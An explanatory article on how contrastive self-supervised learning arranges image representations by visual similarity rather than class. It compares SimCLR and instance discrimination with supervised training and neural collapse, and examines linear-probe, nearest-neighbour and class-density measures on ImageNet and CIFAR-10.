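# How contrastive learning groups images by visual similarity rather than class, and what this means for the learned representations

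## How contrastive and supervised training arrange images

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled images. The network learns to match altered copies of the same picture and to tell copies of different pictures apart. The trained network is still useful for recognising classes such as birds and trucks. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a large contrastive network had by 2020 matched the accuracy of a smaller standard network trained with labels.

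A network trained contrastively, without class labels, is usually said to group pictures that look alike. A bird photographed against the sky may land closer to an airplane against the sky than to another bird on a branch. Supervised training, in which a network learns to predict labels supplied by people, tends to group all the birds together. This difference affects how well a network performs on tasks it was not trained for and what people can conclude from its groupings.

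An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's representation. In ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network that many of the studies use, the list has 2,048 numbers. If these numbers are treated as coordinates, each image is a point and a dataset is a cloud of points. Researchers usually measure closeness with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two points as seen from the origin. It is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

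### The contrastive loss

The standard contrastive method is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) presented in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. It takes a batch of N images and makes two randomly altered copies of each, called views. The alterations are called augmentations. SimCLR crops a random part of the image and enlarges it to full size, then distorts the colours and blurs the result. For any given view, called the anchor, the other view of the same image is the positive, and the remaining 2N − 2 views in the batch are the negatives. With SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 images, each anchor has 8,190 negatives.

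The choice of augmentations largely determines what the encoder can learn. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues observed that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. A network could therefore match crops by colour and learn little about objects. Colour distortion prevents this. When Chen and colleagues raised its strength from one eighth to full, the ImageNet accuracy of a simple classifier using the representations rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%.

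For each anchor, training then poses a multiple-choice question: which of the other views in the batch is the positive? The loss for one anchor is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{+}/\tau)}{\exp(s_{+}/\tau) + \sum_{k} \exp(s_{k}/\tau)}$$

Here $s_{+}$ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and its positive, each $s_{k}$ is the similarity between the anchor and one negative, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Dividing by a small τ enlarges the differences between similarities before the exponential enlarges them further. The fraction is the positive's share of the total, or softmax weight, and can be read as the probability of correctly choosing the positive. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows as it falls. Training lowers the loss by moving the positive closer to the anchor or the negatives farther from it.

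Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals named this loss InfoNCE in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Instance discrimination, a method from the same year, treated every image as its own class. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) notes that InfoNCE is still widely used.

SimCLR applies its loss to the output of a projection head, a small two-layer network that reduces the encoder's 2,048-number representation to 128 numbers. After training, the head is discarded and the encoder is kept. Chen and colleagues found that the layer before the head served a classifier more than 10% better than the layer after it. They suspected that the loss removes information about whatever the augmentations vary, and they checked by training small networks to predict how an image had been altered. With four possible rotation angles, the predictions were right 67.6% of the time from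 the encoder's output and 25.6% from the head's output, barely above the 25% expected by chance. So when researchers report that lookalikes sit close together in the representation, they are usually describing an earlier layer than the one the loss acts on.

### A worked example

Suppose the anchor is a view of a bird against blue sky, the temperature is 0.5, and the batch holds only four other views. (The numbers are invented.)

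| View | Similarity to the anchor | Similarity ÷ 0.5 | Exponential | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The anchor's other view (positive) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.05 | 48% |
| Airplane against sky | 0.7 | 1.4 | 4.06 | 32% |
| Bird on a branch | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.49 | 12% |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 8% |

The exponentials add up to about 12.6, the positive's share is 0.48, and the loss is −log 0.48, or about 0.73.

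Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, differentiated the loss and found that the push on a negative's similarity equals the negative's softmax weight divided by the temperature. That gives a push of 0.64 for the airplane, 0.24 for the second bird and 0.16 for the truck. The pull on the positive is the sum of the three, about 1.04. The airplane receives about 62% of the repulsion because it is the negative most similar to the anchor. At a temperature of 0.1, it would receive 99%. The calculation does not use class, and training pushes the second bird away harder than the truck, which is the reverse of what a supervised method would do.

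The loss repels lookalikes more strongly than anything else, yet lookalikes reportedly end up side by side after training. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) splits the loss into two terms, one that rewards agreement between views of the same image and one that rewards spreading all the points out. Neither term specifies which images should be neighbours. Wang and Liu make the same point with a thought experiment in which two images in a finished arrangement trade places, each with all its views, and the loss does not change. An arrangement that puts the bird beside the airplane can therefore score exactly the same as one that puts it beside the truck, so something outside the formula must make encoders settle on the first. Wang and Liu credit heavy augmentation and the "strong abstraction ability" of convolutional networks, the family to which ResNets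 belong. Both explanations are plausible, but their experiments vary the temperature and the treatment of negatives, so they test neither.

The temperature experiments show that how closely images of the same class are grouped depends partly on the temperature used in training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the average similarity between images of the same class was 0.04 at a temperature of 0.07, 0.18 at 0.3 and 0.37 at 1.0. Classification accuracy was highest at 0.3, at 83.3%, compared with 79.8% at 0.07 and 82.2% at 1.0. A low temperature drives apart near neighbours that often belong to the same class, while a high one leaves the points too crowded to separate well. Measurements of how spread out the classes are in contrastive learning are therefore specific to the temperature used.

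### Cross-entropy training and neural collapse

A supervised classifier uses the same kind of encoder with a single linear layer on top, which has one list of weights per class. The layer scores each class by taking the dot product of the representation and that class's weights and adding a constant, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. This has the same form as InfoNCE, with classes as the candidates instead of other images. Using classes greatly changes how images are arranged, because every bird picture now has the same target and nothing in the loss rewards keeping a bird in flight distinct from a bird on a branch.

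In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three standard network designs to classify images from seven datasets, and continued long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. The representations of each class shrank towards their average, which is called within-class collapse. The class averages moved to equal distances from their common centre and to equal angles from one another, as far apart as equal spacing allows. Measured from that centre, the cosine between any two of C class averages approaches −1/(C − 1), which gives an angle of 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. The weights of the final layer also lined up with the class averages, and the classifier in effect chose the class with the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues call these changes together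 neural collapse.

In a fully collapsed representation, the bird class is exactly as far from the airplane class as from the truck class. Distances no longer reflect how much images look alike, either within a class or between classes.

That is a limiting case that holds for the training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, and found that it often vanished on training images but not on new ones. They also argue that it could not vanish on new images, because if a network sent every new image to the correct class point however small its training set, ten training images would be enough to produce the best possible classifier. So supervised training draws new images of a class together, but some scatter remains. In several of their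 experiments, further collapse on the training images made the representation worse for a different task.

Whether contrastive training gathers images by class depends on how the pairs are chosen, not on the contrastive formula itself. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) kept the contrastive set-up but used labels to choose the pairs, counting any two images of the same class as positives. The resulting loss pulls whole classes together, much as cross-entropy does. According to Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, full collapse is impossible without labels, because a collapsed representation would encode only one particular set of labels, and the loss uses none.

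### Two tests that can disagree

Researchers cannot directly inspect representations with thousands of dimensions, so they rely on simple tests. The most common is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The researcher freezes the encoder, uses labels to fit a linear classifier to its representations, and measures how often the classifier is right on new images. A high score means that flat boundaries can separate the classes, because the encoder has put information already present in the pixels into a form that a very simple classifier can use.

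Nearest-neighbour classification (k-NN) requires no fitting. It stores the representations of labelled images, finds the k stored points closest to a new image, and predicts the image's class by a vote among their labels. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, found that 20 neighbours worked best in most of their runs. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) explains that k-NN tests whether distances are meaningful, while a probe tests whether classes are separable.

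Classes can be linearly separable without being grouped by nearest neighbour, and the reverse is also possible. In one example, two classes form parallel, staggered rows one unit apart, with three units between successive points in a row. A straight line between the rows separates the classes perfectly, but every point's nearest neighbour is in the other row, 1.8 units away, so classifying points by their single nearest neighbour always fails. A linear probe can ignore the direction along which a class is stretched, while k-NN counts distance in every direction. In a second example, four tight clumps sit at the corners of a square, with each diagonal pair forming one class. Every point's nearest neighbours share its class, but no straight line separates the two classes.

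The two tests rank encoders almost identically. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, compared 26 models trained without labels and found a rank correlation of 0.99 between the tests after putting the features on a common scale. But an encoder's scores on the two tests can still differ a lot. In the ImageNet figures that Caron and colleagues collected, a supervised ResNet-50 scored 79.3% on both tests, while the SimCLR version scored 69.1% with a linear probe and 60.7% with neighbours. For encoders trained with the label-based contrastive loss, *SINCERE* (2023) reports differences between the tests of less than 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. We would expect SimCLR's larger gap if label-free contrastive training left classes stretched out along directions that a probe can ignore.

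Not all label-free training produces a large gap between linear and nearest-neighbour accuracy. Caron and colleagues' method, DINO, which uses no negatives, scored 77.0% on ImageNet with a linear classifier and 74.5% with a nearest-neighbour classifier, using a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches). MoCo v2, a contrastive method, scored 72.7% and 64.4% with the same architecture.

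Zhang, Lu and Xuan (2023), in *How does Contrastive Learning Organize Images?*, turned these impressions into two testable claims. The first is that images that look alike have similar contrastive representations whatever their class, as with a bird and an airplane that are both dark shapes against blue sky, while images of one class that look different have representations that lie far apart. The second is that classes are what they call locally dense. Most images have neighbours of their own class, because most lookalikes share a class, but the class as a whole does not form a compact group.

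Testing the second claim requires examining how the mix of classes around an image changes as the neighbourhood widens from the nearest few images to hundreds or thousands. A good k-NN score is not enough, because a class in one tight ball and a class in scattered clumps may get the same score. A good probe score is not enough either, because the two long rows would also get one.

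## Telling 1.28 million ImageNet images apart without labels

*Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) is the main source of the idea that an encoder can learn which images look alike by learning to tell them all apart. Wu and colleagues started from the observation that when a network trained on ImageNet's labels classifies a picture of a leopard, it also gives "jaguar" a high score and "bookcase" a very low one. On their conference poster, the ranking runs from leopard, jaguar, cheetah and snow leopard down to lifeboat, shopping cart and bookcase.

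The labels don't specify this ranking. Cross-entropy training treats the 999 wrong classes as equally wrong, so a network that ranked bookcase second could do just as well by that measure. Wu and colleagues concluded that the ranking comes from the images, because leopards and jaguars look alike and a network that responds to one responds somewhat to the other. They then reasoned that training with every image as its own class might similarly bring out which images look alike.

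The labels cannot supply the ranking, but the example does not separate looks from meaning, because a jaguar both resembles a leopard and is closely related to it. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, tested how closely the two are correlated on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They measured closeness in meaning with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of kinds, and closeness in looks with five measures, ranging from pixel differences to which classes trained classifiers confuse. The rank correlation over all pairs of classes was only 0.23, and a measure that records only whether two classes are the same reached 0.17. For example, deer and forests look alike in photographs but are far apart in WordNet, and orchids look quite different from sunflowers although both are flowers.

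The classifiers' confusions correlated with WordNet at 0.39 and with the four simpler measures of visual similarity at 0.21. This counts against the view that visual similarity alone explains the leopard ranking, though perhaps less than it seems, because the simple measures are crude (shifting a picture by one pixel changes its pixel differences a lot) and the five visual measures hardly agreed with one another.

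The ranking also changes during training. In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2025) trained six networks on a subset of ImageNet and compared the final layer's weights for each pair of classes. The match with WordNet improved most in roughly the first 25 passes through the images, well before accuracy levelled off. After that, the networks pushed the most similar classes apart again. This is expected from neural collapse, which would erase the ranking if it were complete. Wu and colleagues' observation therefore depends on supervised training stopping before collapse is complete, as it normally does.

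### Every image its own class

An ordinary classifier for 1.28 million classes would need 1.28 million lists of weights, each learned from a single picture. Exemplar CNN, a 2014 method, worked roughly this way, and Wu and colleagues describe it as too demanding for datasets the size of ImageNet. Their second objection, which matters more here, is that such a classifier compares images with weights, never directly with one another, and that the weights are of no use for a new image.

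So they removed the weights and put the images' own representations in their place. A final layer reduces the encoder's output to 128 numbers and scales the result to length 1, which makes the dot product of two representations equal to their cosine similarity. The probability that a representation **v** belongs to image *i* is then

$$P(i\mid \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}/\tau)}$$

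where $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the stored representation of image *j*, *n* is the number of images and τ is the temperature. Wu and colleagues call this a non-parametric softmax, because it has no class weights to learn. Training raises the probability of the correct image. The formula has the same shape as InfoNCE, with the image's own stored representation as the positive and every other image in the dataset as a negative.

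Training used a temperature of 0.07, and it has to be low for the correct image to get a high probability. Suppose training went perfectly, so that an image had similarity 1 to its own stored representation and 0 to all the others. At a temperature of 1, the correct image would contribute e, or about 2.7, to a total of nearly 1.3 million, so its probability would be about two in a million. At 0.07, it would contribute about 1.6 million to a total of about 2.9 million, so its probability would be 56%.

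Wu and colleagues call the stored representations a memory bank. The bank starts with random vectors, and each time an image comes up in training, its new representation replaces the old one. With 128 numbers per image, the bank for all of ImageNet takes about 600 megabytes.

Comparing each image with 1.28 million others at every step would still be too slow. Noise-contrastive estimation replaces the choice among all the images with a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether a stored representation belongs to the image or was drawn at random. For each image, the network is trained to output yes for the true representation and no for *m* random ones, and the estimated probability of yes is P/(P + m/n). Wu and colleagues set *m* to 4,096. Computing P still requires a sum over all images, so they estimated that sum from the first few batches and treated it as a constant afterwards.

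Training also fluctuated a great deal because each class has only one image, which comes up once per pass through the data. Wu and colleagues added a penalty on the squared distance between an image's new representation and its previous one. This made training smoother and faster.

### Nearest neighbours and linear classifiers

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, few enough to compute the full softmax and check the approximation against it. Nearest-neighbour classification reached 80.8% accuracy with the full softmax. With noise-contrastive estimation, it reached 80.4% using 4,096 random representations but only 42.5% using one. A softmax that instead learned a separate list of class weights for each image reached 63.0%, so comparing images directly with one another made neighbours much more likely to share a class.

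Nearest neighbours also did better than a linear support vector machine, which scored 75.4% on the same representations. SimCLR found the reverse on ImageNet, where the linear probe was ahead by more than eight points. Nearest neighbours would do better if classes were split into separate clumps. One result with one small network does not establish that arrangement, but it fits the description of classes as locally dense.

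On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues used 200 neighbours and gave closer ones more weight in the vote. The table compares their method with the split-brain autoencoder, which learns by predicting some of an image's channels from the others. The autoencoder was the strongest earlier label-free method in their comparison.

| Method and network | Linear classifier | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Split-brain autoencoder, AlexNet | 35.4% | 11.8% |
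| Instance discrimination, AlexNet | 35.6% | 31.3% |
| Instance discrimination, ResNet-18 | 44.5% | 41.0% |
| Instance discrimination, ResNet-50 | 54.0% | 46.5% |

With the same AlexNet network the two methods are almost level under a linear classifier and 20 points apart under nearest neighbours. Both encoders had made information about class available, but only instance discrimination had arranged the images so that distance reflected it. (The two columns use different layers. The linear figures come from the best intermediate layer and the neighbour figures from a 128-number representation, so the gap between them is not a clean measure of how the classes are shaped.)

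The architecture alone did not produce this arrangement. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was only 3.5% for a network with random weights and 3.9% for a ResNet-18 trained on a thousandth of ImageNet. It rose to 23.1% with a tenth of the images and to 41.0% with all of them.

Later work has surpassed these accuracies. Retraining the ResNet-50 with 65,536 negatives and a plain softmax loss brought its linear score to 58.5%, according to the documentation for Wu and colleagues' code, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 88.4% for a label-free network with seven billion parameters, about a point below the best supervised networks. The DINOv3 network learned from far more images and by self-distillation, in which a network learns to match a slowly updated copy of itself.

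### Wrong class, similar picture

The evidence that neighbours look alike, and don't merely share a class, comes from a figure in which Wu and colleagues show the ten nearest training images for pictures from the validation set. In the four best cases, all ten belong to the same class as the query. In the four worst cases, none do, but they still resemble the query, which Wu and colleagues call "a testament to the power of our unsupervised learning objective".

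The worst cases are the informative ones, because in them the encoder matched images that look alike but belong to different classes. But there are only four, Wu and colleagues chose them, and readers have to judge the resemblance by eye. Wu and colleagues also put a longer list online, which shows 20 neighbours for each query beside the neighbours found from raw pixels and from a supervised network. This partly addresses the concern about selection, but readers still have to judge the resemblance themselves.

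The comparison with a supervised network matters because supervised networks also confuse lookalikes. Filus and Żarski found that their networks' errors soon concentrated on classes with similar weights; one late example was a confusion between a wok and a pan. A label-free encoder that confuses similar-looking things is therefore not unusual. Showing that it depends on appearance more than a supervised encoder does would require counting these confusions in both, and the retrieval figure has no counts.

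Wu and colleagues also plot nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet during training, and it kept rising until the end as the loss fell. They infer that the similarity their method captures "aligns well with the semantic annotation of the data". That seems right, and it limits what we can learn from ImageNet accuracy. If lookalikes there usually share a class, grouping by looks and grouping by class will give similar results on most images, so high accuracy doesn't show which of the two an encoder is doing.

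Part of the agreement between visual similarity and class that Wu and colleagues saw comes from how people built the dataset. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that unlabelled training on ImageNet still involves human supervision, since photographers centred an object in the picture and the dataset's makers chose images to fit WordNet categories. Contrastive methods assume that two views of a picture show the same thing and that different pictures show different things, which is reasonable for such pictures but less so for crowded scenes or microscope slides. Lao also points out that DINO-family networks did worse on ImageNet when their training data was expanded with more generic images. Those networks are not contrastive, but they too learn by matching views, so the agreement may not hold for less curated collections.

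### Neighbours during training and on other kinds of images

The images an encoder treats as similar also change as it learns. *With a Little Help from My Friends* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2021) introduced NNCLR, a contrastive method that replaces one of the two views in each positive pair with its nearest neighbour from a large store of recent representations. Early in training, an image's neighbours mostly shared its colour and texture. Later they tended to belong to the same or a related class, and by the end about 57% had the same ImageNet label.

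The rest often had something visible in common. One picture's neighbours were all taken underwater, and a picture from a dog class had neighbours showing other things in cages. Dwibedi and colleagues suspect that some of these mismatches arise because a random crop can miss the object and show only background. The label then doesn't describe the crop, even though the encoder has matched it correctly.

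NNCLR pulls neighbours together during training, which strengthens whatever grouping it finds, so it is not a neutral measure of this change. Its accuracy is still informative. Using neighbours in place of second views raised the linear score from 71.4% to 74.5%, even though many of the neighbours had the wrong label. In a shorter run, Dwibedi and colleagues used the labels to ensure that every neighbour came from the right class, which raised the score from 72.9% to 75.8%. Visually similar images were therefore a usable substitute for images of the same class on ImageNet, though accuracy was about three points lower.

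The neighbours were harder to explain for other kinds of images. In *Extending and Analyzing Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains*, Wallace and Hariharan (2020) trained small networks by instance discrimination on 16 datasets, including bird photographs, handwritten characters and microscope images of tissue. For the bird in their figure, the first and tenth neighbours matched the species reasonably well, but many unrelated birds came between them. They saw no clear trend among the characters either, although several neighbours were correct. Only the tissue images had neighbours that looked reasonably similar.

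An encoder trained on the same birds to predict how far a picture had been rotated gave a much clearer result: the neighbours it found had the same pose but completely different colours. A person might call either kind of match visually similar. Which kind an encoder learns depends on its training task, so a description such as "grouping by visual similarity" needs to specify which visual properties are meant.

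Wallace and Hariharan also found that, across datasets, a lower instance-discrimination loss did not correspond to higher accuracy. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' graph, which follows one run on one dataset, and the loss also depends on the number of images to tell apart. But the finding is a reason not to assume that an encoder that tells images apart well has learned their classes.

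The bird experiment was a hard test because it used about 8,300 training pictures, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and closely related species may differ only in small details of colour or shape. Label-free training can succeed on such distinctions at a larger scale. With a linear classifier, the *DINOv3* network identified plant and animal species in the iNaturalist 2021 photographs with 89.8% accuracy, ahead of the best network in the comparison trained on images paired with text.

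## Which CIFAR-10 images end up as neighbours

Wu and colleagues' retrieval figure shows lookalikes from different classes side by side but gives no counts. Zhang and colleagues provided counts for CIFAR-10, comparing encoders trained with and without labels. They asked whether lookalikes have similar contrastive representations regardless of class, and whether classes are locally dense without forming compact groups. *Exploring Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, another version of the study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), gives the fullest account of their measurements.

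Zhang and colleagues trained three architectures both contrastively and with supervision: ResNet18 (11 million parameters), ResNet101 (44 million) and a vision transformer about as large as ResNet101. Every encoder outputs a vector of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1. Contrastive training ran for 1,200 passes through the data and compared each anchor with 128,000 negatives, about a tenth of which would have shared its class. Supervised training ran for 120 passes, or 600 for the transformer. The team chose settings for stable training rather than the highest possible accuracy.

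### The most and least similar pairs

For each contrastive encoder, Zhang and colleagues searched the training images for the two pictures of different classes with the highest cosine similarity and the two pictures of the same class with the lowest. For ResNet18, the different-class pair was a bird and an airplane, both dark shapes against a blue sky, and the pairs for the other two encoders also look alike. The same-class pairs differ in colour, shape and viewpoint. The supervised encoders separated the bird from the airplane and grouped the mismatched same-class pictures together.

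These examples illustrate the claim well but are weak evidence for it. The figure shows only six pairs, while CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images form about 1.1 billion pairs of images from different classes and 125 million from the same class. Zhang and colleagues also judged by eye whether the pictures look alike.

Choosing extreme pairs also biases the comparison with supervised training. If a pair has a higher similarity score than a billion others under one encoder, its score will be less extreme under almost any other, including a second contrastive encoder. A fairer comparison would also start from the supervised encoders' own most similar pairs across classes. Those pairs might look alike too, since Filus and Żarski's supervised networks confused woks with pans.

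The loss only pulls together views of a single image, so it doesn't directly explain why lookalikes such as the bird and the airplane end up together. One theory is that the views of different images overlap. If cropping and recolouring can turn both pictures into the same patch of blue, pulling each picture towards that patch also pulls the two pictures towards each other. Zhang and colleagues tested this by generating 100 million pairs of views for each of their three lookalike pairs, with one view from each picture. They found no exact matches, which puts the probability of a match below about 4 in 100 million with 95% confidence. They suggest that the grouping comes instead from inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

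This test probably could not have come out any other way. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values, and random crops and colour changes will almost never produce the same values twice, even when both views come from one picture. Zhang and colleagues do not report a comparison of views from the same picture. The theory can also be useful without exact matches, because an encoder will usually give nearly the same representation to two nearly identical patches of blue. The test therefore does not show whether nearly identical views lead the encoder to group similar-looking images together.

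Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2020), who introduced *SCAN*, a method for sorting images into classes without labels, gave an explanation closer to inductive bias. They argued that an encoder has limited capacity, so it must discard whatever doesn't help it tell images apart. Colour alone or a single pixel would not be enough to tell them apart, so the encoder keeps higher-level characteristics, and images that share them end up close together. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

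### Counting neighbours of the same class

The study's main evidence is a measure that Zhang and colleagues call the Class Homogeneity Index (CHI). For each image, they find the k other images with the most similar representations and calculate the fraction that have the same label as that image. CHI is the average of this fraction over all images. It would be 1 if every neighbour had the same class as the image and about 0.1 if the ten classes were mixed at random.

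| Neighbours (k) | Contrastive ResNet18 | Contrastive ResNet101 | Contrastive transformer | Supervised ResNet18 | Supervised ResNet101 | Supervised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.873 | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.876 | 0.866 | 0.847 | 0.967 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.805 | 0.967 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| 500 | 0.779 | 0.795 | 0.668 | 0.967 | 0.961 | 0.988 |
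| 1,000 | 0.709 | 0.727 | 0.527 | 0.966 | 0.961 | 0.988 |

With contrastive training, an image's nearest neighbour shares its class almost nine times in ten. So most lookalikes in CIFAR-10 belong to the same class, and the bird beside the airplane is an exception. The share of same-class neighbours falls as more neighbours are counted, whereas with supervised training it hardly changes between one neighbour and a thousand.

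CHI is an average over all k neighbours, including the closest, so it understates how much class agreement falls with distance. The table implies that about 64% of the 501st to 1,000th neighbours share the image's class for the contrastive ResNet18, and only 39% for the transformer. Both figures are well above the 10% expected by chance.

Each class has 5,000 training images, so a thousand neighbours are only a fifth of a class. If a class formed a compact group well away from the others, nearly all of the thousand would belong to it. The decline is therefore good evidence that contrastive classes are not compact and well separated. (If Zhang and colleagues had used the test images, with 1,000 per class, part of the decline at the largest k would simply come from running out of birds.)

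The fall in CHI as more distant neighbours are included is weaker evidence that the classes are broken into scattered clumps. If all the birds formed one loose cloud that touched the airplane cloud along one side, a bird near the boundary would have mostly birds among its closest neighbours and more and more airplanes among its distant ones, so CHI would also fall. To tell a loose cloud from separate clumps, one would have to check whether the birds far from a given bird are still connected to it through other birds.

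Zhang and colleagues suggest that the transformer's CHI falls fastest because transformers have a weaker inductive bias. A convolutional network combines nearby pixels by design, while a transformer has to learn from the data how the parts of a picture relate. But the contrastive transformer also had the lowest CHI at k = 1, and transformers tend to need more training data than CIFAR-10 provides, so its CHI may fall faster only because it learned less.

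### Scores on training images

Scoring the supervised encoders on images whose labels they had already seen would inflate their CHI, because training pushes those images into tight class groups. Zhang and colleagues don't state which images they used for CHI, but two details suggest they used the training set. They took the lookalike pairs from it, and they plotted 25,000 images in another part of the study. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, according to its listing on OpenI, a code-sharing site.

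The supervised scores are also too high for unseen images. Suppose an encoder groups each image tightly with the others it assigns to the same class, and assigns the correct class with probability a. Two images in the same group then share a true class with a probability of about a², so a CHI of 0.966 would require an accuracy of about 98.3%, and the transformer's 0.988 would require 99.4%. The supervised classifier that Van Gansbeke and colleagues used as a reference reached 93.8% on held-out CIFAR-10 images. Encoders that nobody had tuned for accuracy are unlikely to have done so much better, so they were almost certainly scored on images they had trained on.

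An accuracy of 93.8% would give a CHI of about 0.88 if the neighbours were also held-out images, or up to 0.94 if they were training images already grouped correctly. The contrastive ResNet18 has a CHI of 0.894 at k = 1. So on new images, supervised training might have little or no advantage over contrastive training among the very nearest neighbours.

The difference at k = 1,000 is harder to explain away. Even a supervised score of 0.88 would be well above the contrastive 0.709, and contrastive training used no labels that could inflate its score. On new images, the supervised line would probably not stay perfectly flat, since Hui and colleagues found that new images scatter more around their class averages than training images do. But the scatter would have to be very large for the supervised score to fall as much as the contrastive score does.

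Caron and colleagues' results on held-out ImageNet images support this. With ResNet-50, the supervised encoder's nearest-neighbour accuracy was 17 to 19 points higher than that of the contrastive encoders, SimCLR and MoCo v2, so the supervised advantage among neighbours also exists on new images and is large on ImageNet. These figures don't measure how the mix of classes changes as the neighbourhood grows, which is the part of CHI that bears on whether classes are compact.

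### Two measures of how tightly a class is packed

Zhang and colleagues used two further measures to separate local from global density. The first is the Calinski-Harabasz score, or CH score, a standard measure from 1974. It compares how far apart the class averages are with how far images lie from their own class average:

$$\mathrm{CH}=\frac{\sum_{c} n_c\lVert\mu_c-\mu\rVert^2/(C-1)}{\sum_{c}\sum_{x\in c}\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert^2/(n-C)}$$

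Here $n$ is the number of images, $C$ the number of classes, $n_c$ the number of images in class $c$, $\mu_c$ their average and $\mu$ the average of all images. The score is high when each class is a compact ball far from the others. Zhang and colleagues call this arrangement globally dense. A class stretched into a line or split into pieces gets a low score, even if its pieces are well separated from other classes.

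The second measure, their own Relative Local Density (RLD), treats the images as a network of links and is calculated in three steps.

1. Take the distance between each pair of representations, divide it by the average distance and by the square root of the number of dimensions, and reverse the sign, so that closer pairs score higher.
2. Divide the result by a constant T, take the exponential and square it. This gives the strength of the link between the two images. T is also called a temperature but has nothing to do with the one used in training. A low T concentrates the strength on the closest images. Each link is then divided by the total strengths at its two ends, which keeps images in crowded regions from dominating.
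3. Calculate how much more of the link strength falls within classes than would be expected by chance.

The last quantity is the network's modularity:

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij}-\frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right]\delta(y_i,y_j)$$

$A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between images $i$ and $j$, $d_i$ is the total strength of the links at image $i$, and $2m$ is the sum of $d_i$ over all images. $\delta(y_i,y_j)$ is 1 when the two images have the same label and 0 otherwise. Labels assigned at random give a score near 0. The highest possible score is 0.5 for two equal classes and 0.9 for ten equal classes.

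An invented example shows how the two measures can disagree. Eight images lie on a line in four close pairs, at 0 and 1, 10 and 11, 20 and 21, and 30 and 31. Only the labels change.

| Classes of the four pairs, left to right | CH score | RLD (T = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, truck, bird, truck | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Bird, bird, truck, truck | 23.8 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the class averages are ten units apart, at 10.5 and 20.5, and most images are about ten units from their own average. In the second row, the averages are twenty units apart and the images are about five units from their own average, so the CH score is sixteen times higher. RLD is the same in both rows because each image's link to its partner is about 65,000 times stronger than its next strongest link, and partners always share a class. Classes arranged as in the first row are locally dense but not globally dense.

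Zhang and colleagues calculated both measures for finished encoders and for encoders saved partway through training, and compared them with linear-probe accuracy. The CH score rose with accuracy in supervised training but stayed almost constant in contrastive training, where its rank correlation with accuracy was negative. RLD correlated positively with accuracy for both kinds of training, and within each architecture the two correlations were nearly equal.

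The nearly constant CH score is more informative than the negative correlation, because a rank correlation ignores the size of differences and these were small. Contrastive accuracy improved without the classes becoming more compact, as one might expect from a loss that rewards spreading images out. The positive correlations for RLD are also easy to overrate, because encoders saved from the same run are not independent and anything that increases steadily during training will correlate with accuracy. A low CH score doesn't imply that classes are hard to separate, since it includes scatter in every direction, not only along the line between class centres.

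The formula for RLD also has a problem. It divides by the square root of the number of dimensions, which has no effect in the one-dimensional example but means dividing by about 22.6 for 512 dimensions. At T = 0.1, the raw link to an exact duplicate would then be only 2.4 times as strong as the link to an image at the average distance. Tens of thousands of distant images would outweigh the few close ones, so RLD would hardly be local. It would then largely follow the CH score, but it did not do so for contrastive training, so the code may weight close images more heavily than the printed formula implies. CHI does not have this ambiguity, so it is better evidence for local density.

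Zhang and colleagues also plotted the representations with t-SNE, a method that maps points into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours close together. Its perplexity setting determines roughly how many neighbours count for each point, and they used values of 25, 2,500 and 24,900 for 25,000 images. As the perplexity rose, the classes blurred into one another in the contrastive representations but stayed distinct in the supervised ones. This agrees with the CHI figures but adds little independent support, because the plots show the same encoders and must include at least 15,000 training images.

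### Linear and graph-based classifiers

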